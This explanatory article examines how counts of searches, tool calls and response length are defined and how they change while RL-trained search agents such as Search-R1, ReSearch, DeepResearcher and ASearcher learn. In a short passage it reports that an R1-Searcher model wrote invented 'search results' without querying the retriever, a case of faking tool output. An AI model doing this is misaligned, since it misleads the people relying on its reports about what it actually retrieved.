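# How search-call counts change while open search agents are trained with reinforcement learning

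## What is being counted when a search agent's training curve rises?

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, and sometimes open web pages, before it answers a question. A prompt alone can get a capable model to do this, but since early 2025 many research groups have instead trained models to do it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts thousands of questions, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Papers on these agents often plot some count of searches against training steps, and the count often rises. Papers define this count differently, and some of the differences are big enough to turn a rise into a flat line.

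### One episode

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at one question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called "Curious" was born. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to put any query between search markers and to put its final answer between answer markers. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and then a query about the perfume. When it writes the closing search marker, the surrounding program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and adds the results to the text, by default the top three passages. The model then continues writing. The results name Britney Spears, so it searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. Although it now has the answer, it searches a third time, for the location of McComb, before answering. Jin, Zeng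 and colleagues interpret that third search as self-verification.

So this episode has a search count of three, though only two of the searches were needed to get the answer. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes another three-search episode, which adds the same amount to a training curve but used its searches differently. The first query, for a Mexican politician, returned pages about someone else with a similar name, the second corrected this, and the third found the election result that the question asked about.

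The Search-R1 prompt includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want," but the code stops an episode after four actions. The final answer counts as an action, so an agent that sends one query at a time can search at most three times and still answer. Malformed actions also count toward the four. The perfume episode had already reached this limit.

When the episode ends, a program computes the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Search-R1 uses exact match, which gives 1 if the answer string equals the reference and 0 otherwise. ReSearch uses F1, which measures word overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. An agent that answered just "McComb", one word of a two-word reference, would get 0 under exact match and 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), about 0.67, under F1. ReSearch also gives 0.1 to an episode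 with no overlap if its format is correct. None of these rewards contains a term for searching, so a rising search count under them is a side effect of training for better answers.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It splits training into two stages, and the first gives a reward of 0.5 for making at least one search and another 0.5 for correct format, regardless of the answer. The second stage drops the search reward and scores answers with F1. In such a run, the search reward directly explains an increase in search calls during the first stage.

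### The questions and the search engine

The number of searches an episode needs depends on the question. A single-hop question can be answered from one passage. The usual single-hop training set is Natural Questions (NQ), which contains real queries that people typed into Google. A multi-hop question, like the perfume one, requires facts from more than one document. The three large multi-hop sets are HotpotQA, whose questions crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles; 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combines Wikipedia text with structured facts from Wikidata; and MuSiQue, which chains single-hop questions so that the answer to one is needed for the next.

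Search-R1 trains on a mix of NQ and HotpotQA, ReSearch on MuSiQue alone, and R1-Searcher on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. This difference is reason enough not to compare the heights of their curves. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) still trains on NQ and HotpotQA and tests on the same seven sets as Search-R1, which are the four above plus TriviaQA and PopQA (single-hop) and Bamboogle (multi-hop).

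The "search engine" in most of these experiments is a retriever running over a stored copy of Wikipedia. A keyword retriever such as BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. A dense retriever such as E5 turns the query and every passage into vectors and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's, so it can find a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.

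Dense retrievers usually do better than BM25, but not on every dataset. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured recall, roughly how often the right material is retrieved, for agents trained with each retriever. On NQ, the dense retriever E5 with exact search reached 0.462, against 0.216 for BM25. On HotpotQA the two were nearly equal (0.276 and 0.273), and on 2WikiMultiHopQA BM25 was slightly ahead, 0.216 to 0.198.

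### From reward to update

Training uses a single reward at the end of an episode to adjust the probability of every token the model wrote. It does this through the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the episode, or a point within it, turned out than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline.

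GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) takes it from other attempts at the same question. The model tries each question several times, five in ReSearch, and the advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of five attempts search twice and get the answer right, and the other three search once and get it wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Every token in a correct attempt gets the +1.2, including the tokens that opened the second query, so searching twice becomes more likely even though the reward depends only on the answer. If the correct attempts had searched once and the wrong ones twice, the same calculation would have pushed the search count down. If all five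 attempts succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its baseline from a second model, the critic or value model, which learns during training to predict the reward from the text so far. With the settings in Search-R1, the advantage at a token is essentially the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 just before the second query and 0.8 once the useful passage has arrived. If the episode then earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the query gets an advantage of 0.7 and the text after the passage gets only 0.2. In principle, this lets PPO give more credit to the search that found the useful passage, but the critic must first learn to predict the reward well, and its errors affect the updates.

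Reinforce++, which R1-Searcher uses, has no critic either. It compares an episode's reward with the rewards of the whole batch, rather than just those of other attempts at the same question. If all five attempts at an easy question are correct, they can all receive a positive advantage, whereas GRPO would give them zero.

PPO and GRPO also share a brake. For each token the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the episode, and maximises

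min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Search-R1 and ReSearch both use ε = 0.2, so the objective gives no further gain for raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round, or for lowering a bad token's by more than 20%. This is part of the reason search counts mostly change gradually, over tens or hundreds of steps.

The formula should not apply to every token in the episode, because the model didn't write all of them. In the perfume example, Wikipedia supplied most of the text. If the algorithm applied the formula to the retrieved passages too, it would train the model to produce Wikipedia paragraphs whenever an answer was right. These systems therefore keep retrieved tokens in the context, where the model can read them, but mask them out of the loss. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) gives discouraging direct copying and keeping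 training stable as the reasons for masking.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained models with and without the mask. Average exact match over the seven test sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it for a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, and 0.303 with it and 0.262 without it for a 3B model. However, the 3B model did slightly better without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where both versions scored very low.

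### Searches, tool calls, turns and pages

Search-R1 and *R-Search* (2025), a similar system, both plot "valid" searches. In Search-R1, a query reaches the search engine only if the model puts it between the right markers. Otherwise, the program inserts a line telling the model to rethink. A count of valid searches can therefore rise because the model tries to search more often or because a larger share of its attempts are correctly formatted. Better formatting may explain part of the rise early in training. Jin, Yoon and colleagues found that a model specialised for reasoning was slow to start searching, which they attributed mainly to trouble learning the call format.

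R1-Searcher describes a case in which the model wrote the document markers itself and filled in invented "search results" without sending the retriever a query. A casual reader could mistake this text for a search.

Tool calls include more than searches. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent, ASearcher, a search engine that returns snippets with links and a browser that fetches a page from its address. One search followed by three page visits therefore counts as four tool calls. An agent that learned to read more pages while searching just as often would show a rising tool-call curve. More recent papers often plot this kind of total, such as "average tool calls" in *EG-GRPO* (2026) and "average tool call steps" in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026). Readers can't recover the number of searches from such a total unless the paper breaks it down by tool.

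A turn is one cycle in which the model writes, acts and receives a result. Some designs allow one tool call per turn. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), for example, defines each turn as one tool call, so its tool budget is also its turn limit. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) instead has the agent send several queries in parallel, which increases the number of searches without adding turns.

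The number of turns and the number of searches can also differ unintentionally. In *Search-R1, Re-examined*, Su (2026) retrained Search-R1-style agents with a limit of four turns, which should leave room for three searches, but some runs peaked at about four searches per question. Su's explanation is that a single turn can contain more than one query, so the turn limit is not a hard limit on searches.

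Browsing depth, the number of pages or page segments an agent opens, is another separate quantity. Search-R1 and ReSearch agents don't open pages, because the passages arrive with the search results. *Lost in the Maze* describes a common design in which one tool call runs a search and then scrapes every page it returns, so the agent may take in ten pages in a single call.

None of these counts measures whether the extra activity turned up anything new. *KARL* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by tracking how many unique documents an agent has retrieved after each successive query. Ten rewordings of one query might add ten to a count of searches but very few documents to KARL's count.

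### Response length

The two best-known papers define response length differently, though it looks like the simplest of these quantities. Chen and colleagues count the tokens in the model's output, excluding retrieval results. Jin, Zeng and colleagues include the retrieved passages and attribute the later growth of their length curve to those passages.

Suppose an agent writes 300 tokens per episode, counting its reasoning, queries and answer, and each search adds 500 tokens of passages, which is Search-R1's cap on retrieved content. The episode is 800 tokens long with one search and 1,800 with three. Going from one search to three therefore more than doubles the response length by Search-R1's definition, which includes retrieved passages, but leaves it at 300 tokens by ReSearch's, which excludes them.

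For that reason, a rise in the Search-R1 length curve largely reflects a rise in the number of searches, and citing it as separate evidence that the model has learned to reason at greater length would count the same increase twice. The ReSearch curve can support a claim about how much the model writes, but some of its growth comes from the added searches, since each one needs a query and usually a sentence or two of reasoning to introduce it.

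### Averages, longest episodes and test sets

Most plotted curves are averages over a batch of episodes, and an average can move a long way on the strength of very few of them. Imagine a batch of four episodes with 1, 1, 2 and 4 searches. The average is 2.0 and the maximum is 4. Later in training three of the episodes are exactly as they were and the longest has grown to 12 searches. Keeping the assumption of 300 written tokens per episode and 500 retrieved tokens per search, the numbers look like this:

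| Episode | Searches, earlier | Searches, later | Length with passages, earlier | Length with passages, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 2,300 | 6,300 |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| Maximum | 4 | 12 | 2,300 | 6,300 |

The average search count has doubled, but the count did not change on three questions out of four, and the median is still 1.5. A paper could accurately report from these results that the agent "doubled its searching", or that its episodes "reach 12 searches".

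Figures for the longest episodes show how far an agent can go, but not how long a typical episode is. Gao and colleagues report that ASearcher's tool calls exceed 100 turns during training, under a limit of 128, and that its output exceeds 400,000 tokens. The turn figure would be true even if only a handful of episodes were that long.

A histogram of searches per episode answers this question, but papers rarely print one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) does. For each of three reward designs, it sorts 67,569 episodes by number of searches, with a separate bin for episodes that ran out of turns before answering. The design that rewarded only exact match put far more episodes in that bin than the other two did. An average would combine those failures with episodes in which the agent searched a lot and then answered.

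The search count on a training curve also depends on which questions are in the current batch. A batch with more multi-hop questions can show more searches without any change in the model, and in a small batch chance alone produces large swings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained on batches of just two questions with eight attempts each. The share of correct episodes per batch fluctuated between 0 and 0.94, with no steady upward trend after the fifth of ten passes through the data. Yet saved copies of the model were still improving on one fixed category of questions, where the share solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 0.78 to 0.81 between steps 850 and 1,000. These figures measure accuracy, but a search count averaged over 16 episodes is also prone to this noise. Search-R1 uses batches of 512, so its curves should be much less noisy.

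Measuring on a fixed test set keeps the questions constant but usually doesn't show how the search count changed during training. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports average search turns for trained agents on five test sets, for instance 2.02 for one trained with the Search-R1 method and 2.57 for one trained with a method called Tree-GRPO. These averages can be used to compare the two finished agents, but they don't show whether either agent's search count rose or fell during training.

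The search count also depends on which saved copy of the model researchers evaluate. They often choose the one with the best test score, which may come from early in the run. In one of Su's experiments, where the search engine returned nothing, the best-scoring copy made about 1.25 searches per question, while the run's training curve climbed from about 1.1 to about 3.2.

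## How did search counts move in the first runs, which allowed ten searches or fewer?

Search counts rose in nearly every case. Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher all appeared in March 2025, and agents trained on the live web followed within months. Wherever the researchers describe how the number of searches or tool calls changed during one of these runs, it ended higher than it began. Some counts climbed together with response length, some climbed while response length fell, and one levelled off for a while before climbing again. The researchers describe these curves in words without giving starting or final counts, so it is harder to tell how large the increases were.

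### Runs with no reward for searching

The Search-R1 curves come from one run of one model. Jin and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They used PPO for 500 steps, with the limit of four actions. For roughly the first 100 steps, response length fell sharply while reward improved only slightly, which they attribute to the model dropping filler words and adapting to the task. Length and reward then both rose, and length eventually stabilised. The number of valid searches rose during training, and Jin and colleagues report that the model learned to search frequently after step 100.

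The 100-step figure probably depends heavily on the training schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, rose gradually to its full value over the first 28.5% of the run, or about 142 steps, so the whole drop in length happened while updates were still smaller than they would later be. PPO's critic also needs some training before its predictions are useful, and Jin and colleagues give this as the reason PPO improves more slowly than GRPO. With a shorter warm-up, the same model might have finished this phase much sooner.

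The search count could also change very little, because the action limit allows an agent that sends one query at a time at most three searches before its answer. Questions from NQ need one passage and those from HotpotQA usually need two, so a rise from one search per question to two would double the count and be about as much searching as these questions require.

Chen and colleagues plotted four ReSearch runs, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 7B and 32B. They trained with GRPO on 19,938 MuSiQue questions for two passes in batches of 256, or about 156 steps. They don't state a limit on searches, and an episode continues until the model ends its output. ReSearch still belongs with the short runs because a MuSiQue question chains only two to four single-hop questions, so the agent has little reason to search dozens of times.

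The average number of searches grew throughout training at both sizes. Response length generally grew too, and was higher for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models. But at 32B, the length fell for the first 20 steps and didn't start rising again until about step 60. The search count could keep growing during this dip because ReSearch's length measure excludes retrieved text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger models know more, so at first they write long responses from memory instead of searching. Once the rewards favour searching, the models write less from memory and their responses get shorter. Presumably the length recovers later because each additional search adds some reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about what produced the plotted averages. Plotting the share of episodes with no search would have tested it directly.

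It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation for Search-R1. If base models start with a lot of filler that training removes, the 7B base model in ReSearch should also have shown a dip in length, especially since ReSearch counts only the text that the model writes. ReSearch reports a dip only at 32B. The two groups used different prompts, rewards, algorithms and training questions, any of which could account for the difference. An early fall in length therefore occurs in some runs but not all.

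In ReSearch, reward rose steeply for the first 20 steps and slowly after that, but the number of searches kept growing for well over a hundred steps after the steep rise ended. Some of the early rise in reward may come from the 0.1 that ReSearch gives for correct formatting when the answer is wrong, which is an easy gain for a model that starts out producing malformed episodes.

### A reward for the first search

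Song and colleagues allowed R1-Searcher up to eight searches per episode. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first training stage, the model receives a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of its answer.

This reward pushes the search count up only until every episode includes a search. Suppose a batch has ten correctly formatted episodes, and two of them include a search. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other eight get 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantage is +2 for each episode with a search and −0.5 for each of the others. Searching quickly becomes more common. Once all ten episodes include a search, they all get a reward of 1, whether they make one search or eight, so every advantage is zero and the push disappears.

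The search reward can therefore explain a rise in the average from near zero to about one search per episode, but not directly a further rise to three. Any growth beyond the first search most likely comes from the second stage, in which the reward depends on the answer.

The first stage was also short. It used 350 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 5,600 episodes, while the second used 8,148 questions, or about 130,000 episodes, so only around 4% of the training episodes offered a reward for searching. When Song and colleagues left out the first stage, the Llama model skipped retrieval entirely and answered questions directly. An outcome reward can only favour searching if some sampled episodes include a search, and the first stage makes sure that they do.

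In the second stage, the format rules still affect searching, but less directly. Each episode earns its F1 score, between 0 and 1, and a malformed episode also loses 2 points. Song and colleagues refined the rules to forbid the invented search results described earlier, so an episode that contains them loses twice as many points as a correct answer can earn.

The choice of training questions probably encouraged searching as well. Song and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt candidate questions with access to a search engine, and trained only on those that took at least ten attempts to answer correctly. The model would have been able to answer few of these from memory.

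R1-Searcher reports retrieval counts in plots that compare training choices, such as the algorithm, the reward and the difficulty of the data. Song and colleagues say which run searched more for most of these comparisons, though not for the one between answer rewards. They don't describe how the count changed over the whole of any single run. Their paper is therefore better evidence about what raises or lowers the count than about how it usually changes during training.

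### Training on the live web

The agents above searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, where the same query always returns the same passages. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the same name on the open web. The agent has two tools. One sends queries to a search engine and returns the title, address and a snippet for each of the top ten results. The other passes web addresses to a separate browsing agent, which reads a page one segment at a time. After each segment, the browsing agent saves anything relevant and decides whether to read on. When it stops, it sends the saved material to the main agent.

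Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each step used 256 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 episodes. An episode could include up to ten tool calls before the final answer, so one step could generate as many as 40,960 calls. They built a cluster of 50 servers to handle the requests, and had to deal with rate limits and websites that block automated visitors. To save money, they stored search results for a period such as seven days and reused them whenever an agent sent an identical query. The ten-call limit is partly a way to control costs at that scale.

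The reward was the F1 score of the answer, or −1 for a malformed episode, with no bonus for using tools. The questions came from NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and three quarters of them were multi-hop. To remove questions that the starting model could answer from memory, Zheng and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question without search and dropped the question if any response contained the correct answer. This filter makes the training set better for teaching search, but it also means that an episode with no tool calls would rarely score well, so the agent had a stronger incentive to search than on an unfiltered set.

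The F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55 over training. Zheng and colleagues grouped the questions by number of hops, and the average number of turns rose in all four groups. After step 34, it kept rising only for the four-hop questions. They conclude that the agent was still learning to retrieve more information for the harder questions.

This breakdown is more informative than the single average in Search-R1 or ReSearch because it largely rules out a changing mix of single-hop and multi-hop questions as the cause of the rise. It makes sense that the other groups levelled off early if an agent stops adding turns once it can usually find what it needs. Under the ten-call limit, call counts can also grow more on a four-hop question than on an easy one. An agent that makes one search and one page visit per hop would use two calls on a single-hop question and eight on a four-hop one.

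The turn count leaves out much of what the agent does, because one search call can contain several queries and one browsing call can cover many segments of a page.

Response length kept rising in all four groups, including the groups with easier questions, whose turn counts had levelled off. Zheng and colleagues attribute the longer responses to double-checking, refinement and planning. In one of their examples, the agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call and then makes further calls to verify it, much like the third search in the Search-R1 perfume episode. But such checking adds turns, so it can't be the main reason responses kept getting longer after turn counts levelled off. That growth could come from more text within each turn or, if the length includes them, longer results from the browsing agent.

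A later live-web run used almost the same settings but a quite different reward. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called WebFilter to use search operators, which narrow a web search. For example, "site:imdb.com" restricts the results to one website. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO, 4,096 episodes per step and a limit of ten retrievals. WebFilter has no separate browsing tool, so all its tool calls are searches.

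The number of tool calls rose early in training, levelled off around step 20 and then rose again. Average response length grew from about 1,000 tokens to nearly 2,000. Both measures are averages over the evaluation datasets, so a change in the mix of training questions can't explain the pause or the second rise. On TriviaQA, the F1 score rose from about 0.52 to about 0.77. Dai and colleagues describe the agent as following a policy of minimising excessive queries, although it made more queries later in training than at the start.

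Part of this rise may come from the reward. For a correctly formatted episode, Dai and colleagues compute

0.4 × correct + 0.2 × useful operator + 0.4 × F1

A separate language model scores each of the first two terms 0 or 1. If the total is zero but at least one query contained an operator, the episode gets 0.1 instead. An episode with a completely wrong answer can therefore get 0.1 or 0.2, but only if it includes a search.

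A bonus of 0.1 can matter a great deal even when the maximum reward is 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard question are completely wrong, and four of them earn the 0.1 bonus for using an operator. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so those four attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve get about −0.6. The advantages would be the same if the four had earned a full reward of 1 and the rest nothing. WebFilter's reward therefore pushes the agent strongly towards episodes with operator queries on a question from which it would learn nothing under a plain F1 reward.

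One such query is enough for the bonus, so as in R1-Searcher the reward doesn't increase with the number of searches. Still, an agent that sends more queries has more chances to include an operator, and to include one that the judge considers useful. Dai and colleagues trained versions without these reward terms and compared their accuracy and use of operators. Operators appeared in more than 75% of queries with the operator reward and fewer than 10% without it. They didn't compare the number of tool calls, so their results can't separate the bonus's effect on search counts from the effect of looking for better answers.

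Dai and colleagues take the longer responses as a sign of more detailed and comprehensive output. That can't apply to the final answers, because extra words lower the F1 score. For a two-word reference answer, an exact match scores 1, while a ten-word answer containing both words scores 2 × 2 / (10 + 2), or about 0.33. The additional thousand tokens must be almost entirely reasoning, queries or, if the measure includes them, search results.

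### Several queries in one search

The number of searches is a weaker measure of how much an agent looks up when each search contains more queries. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (Zhao, Yu and Xu, 2025) trains an agent called ExpandSearch to send several versions of a query at once. A separate model with fixed weights briefly summarizes the results, and the agent sees only that summary. In one example, the agent is asked who formed the South Korean boy group whose debut album was *2014 S/S*. It sends three differently worded queries to identify the group, WINNER, and then three more to find the company that formed it, YG Entertainment. The episode contains two searches but six queries, and the "search frequency" in the paper's training curve could mean either.

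Zhao and colleagues report that search frequency rose smoothly during training, along with reward and response length. They built on the Search-R1 code and kept most of its recipe, including PPO, 500 steps, batches of 512, the learning-rate schedule and the mix of NQ and HotpotQA questions. Their reward is exact match plus 0.2 for correct format.

Zhao and colleagues don't mention the early fall in length that Jin and colleagues saw under nearly the same training schedule. The starting model may be the reason, since an instruction-tuned model would probably have less filler to lose. Zhao and colleagues trained both base and instruction-tuned models, at 3B and 7B, and don't identify which one the curves show. The format reward, which Search-R1 lacked, could also have changed the early part of the run.

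Zhao and colleagues describe the growth in searching as something the agent learned on its own. That is reasonable for the number of searches, since no part of the reward depends on it, but less so for the number of queries per search, because the prompt tells the agent to write several varied queries each time. They also link the longer responses to more comprehensive answers, but the problem described for WebFilter applies even more strongly here. Exact match gives 0 to any answer that adds words to "YG Entertainment", so the extra length must come before the answer.

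### A possible duplicate of the ReSearch curves

*KunLunBaizeRAG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results similar to those of ReSearch, but it does not appear to be an independent replication. The paper describes 7B and 32B models, called Baize, whose search counts increased consistently throughout training. It also reports that the 32B model's response length fell for the first 20 steps and rose again after about step 60. An independent replication would have been good evidence that this dip at 32B is repeatable.

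There are strong reasons not to treat the search curves in KunLunBaizeRAG as evidence independent of ReSearch. The passage describing the curves is nearly identical in the two papers, including the suggested explanation. KunLunBaizeRAG refers readers to Figure 3 for the length and search curves, which is where ReSearch shows them, but its own curves are in Figure 2. Its abstract reports gains of 14.82% and 15.46% for the 32B model, the same gains that ReSearch reports. Both papers also give eight scores at the 32B size for each of four shared baseline methods. Of these 32 scores, 21 are exactly 1.00 lower in KunLunBaizeRAG than in ReSearch, even though the two papers name different underlying models.

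The training method also makes the match harder to believe. Li and colleagues used a different algorithm and a dataset of 600,000 samples, and they trained the model on the format of retrieval before starting reinforcement learning. A model prepared this way should already tend to search. Yet they attribute the early dip to the 32B model starting out with long responses that use no retrieval, and ReSearch gives the same explanation for models that had no such preparation. This doesn't show how the overlap came about, but it is safer to count the two papers as one source of evidence about these curves.

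### Comparing the runs

The step numbers can't show which agent learned to search sooner, because the number of episodes and weight updates per step differs between the runs. WebFilter's tool calls levelled off at step 20, after 81,920 episodes. Search-R1, with 512 episodes per step, didn't reach that number until step 160. But Search-R1 made two weight updates per step to WebFilter's one, so it reached 20 updates at step 10 rather than step 20.

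The choice of model limits the evidence more seriously. Leaving KunLunBaizeRAG aside, every curve that the researchers describe in words comes from a Qwen2.5 model. These models evidently searched often enough early in training for an outcome reward to reinforce searching. The one clear test of another family is the Llama model in R1-Searcher, which didn't search at all without a reward for searching. So the evidence that searching increases under an outcome reward alone is strong for Qwen2.5 models between 7B and 32B, but much weaker for language models in general.

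Search counts rose in Search-R1, ReSearch and DeepResearcher even though none of them rewarded searching. Among these runs, those three are the best evidence that training for better answers can increase searching as a side effect. ExpandSearch also supports this, though it is somewhat unclear what its curve counts. WebFilter is weaker evidence because its reward directly favoured some queries.

The table lists the runs with the values that the researchers state in words or that follow from their settings.

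| Run | Model and algorithm | Limit per episode | Steps | Reward for searching | Searches or tool calls | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base, PPO | 4 actions, including the answer | 500, with 512 episodes each | None | Valid searches rise | Falls for about 100 steps, rises, then stabilises |
| ReSearch 7B, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base and instruct, GRPO | None stated | About 156, with 1,280 episodes each | None | Rise throughout | Generally rises |
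| ReSearch 32B, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base and instruct, GRPO | None stated | About 156, with 1,280 episodes each | None | Rise throughout | Falls for 20 steps, rises after about step 60 |
| R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Reinforce++ | 8 searches | Not stated; about 136,000 episodes in total | 0.5 for at least one search, first stage only | Described only in comparisons between runs | Described only in comparisons between runs |
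| DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 10 tool calls | Total not stated, with 4,096 episodes each | None | Turns rise in all four groups; only four-hop still rising after step 34 | Rises in all four groups |
| WebFilter, Dai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 10 searches | Total not stated, with 4,096 episodes each | 0.1 or 0.2 for queries with operators | Rise, level off near step 20, rise again | From about 1,000 to nearly 2,000 tokens |
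| ExpandSearch, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B or 7B, PPO | Not stated | 500, with 512 episodes each | None | Search frequency rises | Rises |

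## How far do tool calls grow when an episode may run to a hundred turns or more?

In the two runs with reported averages, tool calls grew by only a few per episode, from about 11 to more than 16 in one and from 32.7 to 36.3 in the other. The larger numbers people quote, such as ASearcher's 100 turns or the 600 tool calls a later agent can make, come from the longest episodes or are the most the set-up allows. Most of these agents already made many calls before reinforcement learning, because their developers first trained them to imitate long episodes from other models.

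### The case for a longer limit

Gao and colleagues released ASearcher in August 2025 and argued that limits of ten turns or fewer stop agents from learning complex search strategies. If a question takes 15 calls and the limit is ten, the model can only get the answer right by guessing. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO.

One example question, from GAIA, a benchmark of difficult tasks for AI assistants, asks for a type of animal. The agent has to identify a bacterial species from the clue that its genus is named after Copenhagen, then find the right 2021 article through the species' Wikipedia page, look up papers by two named people, and compare the animals in all of these documents. A 32B Search-R1 agent sent vague queries about several unknowns at once and drew conclusions that its search results did not support.

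Search-o1, which prompts the reasoning model QwQ-32B to search without training it further, made many calls and found the right papers, but missed key information in them. ASearcher, which also starts from QwQ-32B, found the answer and then used more turns to check it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the turn limit, because Search-R1 also had a different starting model and different training questions, and it couldn't open web pages. In a more controlled test, Gao and colleagues forced the trained ASearcher agent to take a minimum number of turns. Its accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, rose as they raised the minimum. This is decent evidence that hard questions need long episodes, but it doesn't show how the same model would have performed if trained with a limit of ten turns.

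Gao and colleagues limited episodes to 128 turns in the main ASearcher run. They trained QwQ-32B with GRPO, without a supervised stage, and used another language model to judge whether each final answer was correct.

### Keeping long episodes from stalling the rest

A limit of 128 turns makes ordinary batch training inefficient, because the model can't update until every episode in the batch has finished. If 63 episodes take five minutes each and one takes an hour, most of the hardware sits idle for 55 minutes. Episode lengths in ASearcher varied enough for this to matter. The longest episodes had dozens more tool calls than the shortest and up to a hundred times as many tokens.

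Some systems reduce the waiting by generating the next batch while the model trains on the current one, but each batch still takes as long as its slowest episode.

ASearcher uses fully asynchronous training, which removes that wait. Each episode sends its own requests to the model and the tools, so a slow web page delays only the episode that requested it. A training step starts as soon as enough episodes have finished to fill a batch, and any episode still running joins a later batch. The model may go through several updates in the meantime, so different versions of it can generate different parts of one long episode.

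Even with this system, training took about 16,000 GPU hours. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) trained Alibaba's *WebSailor* agent on a synchronous system instead, and stopped reinforcement learning after 50 steps, mainly because that system was so slow. A run that short could easily miss slow growth in tool calls.

Asynchronous training can also distort the start of a training curve. Short episodes finish first and fill the first batches, so the average number of tool calls per episode could rise over the first few steps even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. This effect should fade once long episodes are finishing as often as they start.

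### What ASearcher's record figures measure

The first version of the ASearcher paper reports that the longest episodes exceeded 40 turns of tool calls and 150,000 output tokens. The later version raises these figures to 100 turns and 400,000 tokens.

Describing the training curves in the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues write that the agent reached "a maximum of around 40 calls at the 200th step," with peak instances of up to 70. This most likely means that the longest episode in a typical batch had about 40 calls and a few outliers had more. They say the number of calls increased during training but give no average in the text, so how much it grew in a typical episode is unknown. The typical episode was probably much shorter than the longest. If the longest had 150,000 tokens and the shortest had a hundredth of that, the shortest had about 1,500, enough for little more than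 a couple of searches and an answer.

The two versions differ because the later one adds a second stage of training. After the first stage, its model scores 52.8 on GAIA and 42.1 on the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark, the same scores that the first version reports for its finished agent. The 40-turn figure therefore belongs to the first stage, and the 100-turn figure most likely comes from the second.

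The second stage, which began at about step 200, kept only questions that take at least five tool calls to solve. Dropping the easy questions raises the average number of calls even before the model learns anything, and makes very long episodes more likely. Some of the increase from 40 turns to 100 may have come from this change.

The extra length seems to have come from the agent taking more turns, while writing about as much per turn as before. Dividing 150,000 tokens by 40 turns gives 3,750 tokens per turn, and dividing 400,000 by 100 gives 4,000. This comparison assumes that the episodes with the most turns were also the ones with the most tokens.

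### Imitating long episodes first

Most developers of long-running search agents put a supervised stage, called a cold start, before reinforcement learning. They collect complete episodes from other models, usually keep the ones that ended in a correct answer, and train the agent to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls in them.

The reason is that the questions are difficult. Many of these agents target BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One task is to identify a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Human annotators given two hours failed on more than half of the questions. An untrained agent would fail on nearly all of them, so its reward would almost always be zero.

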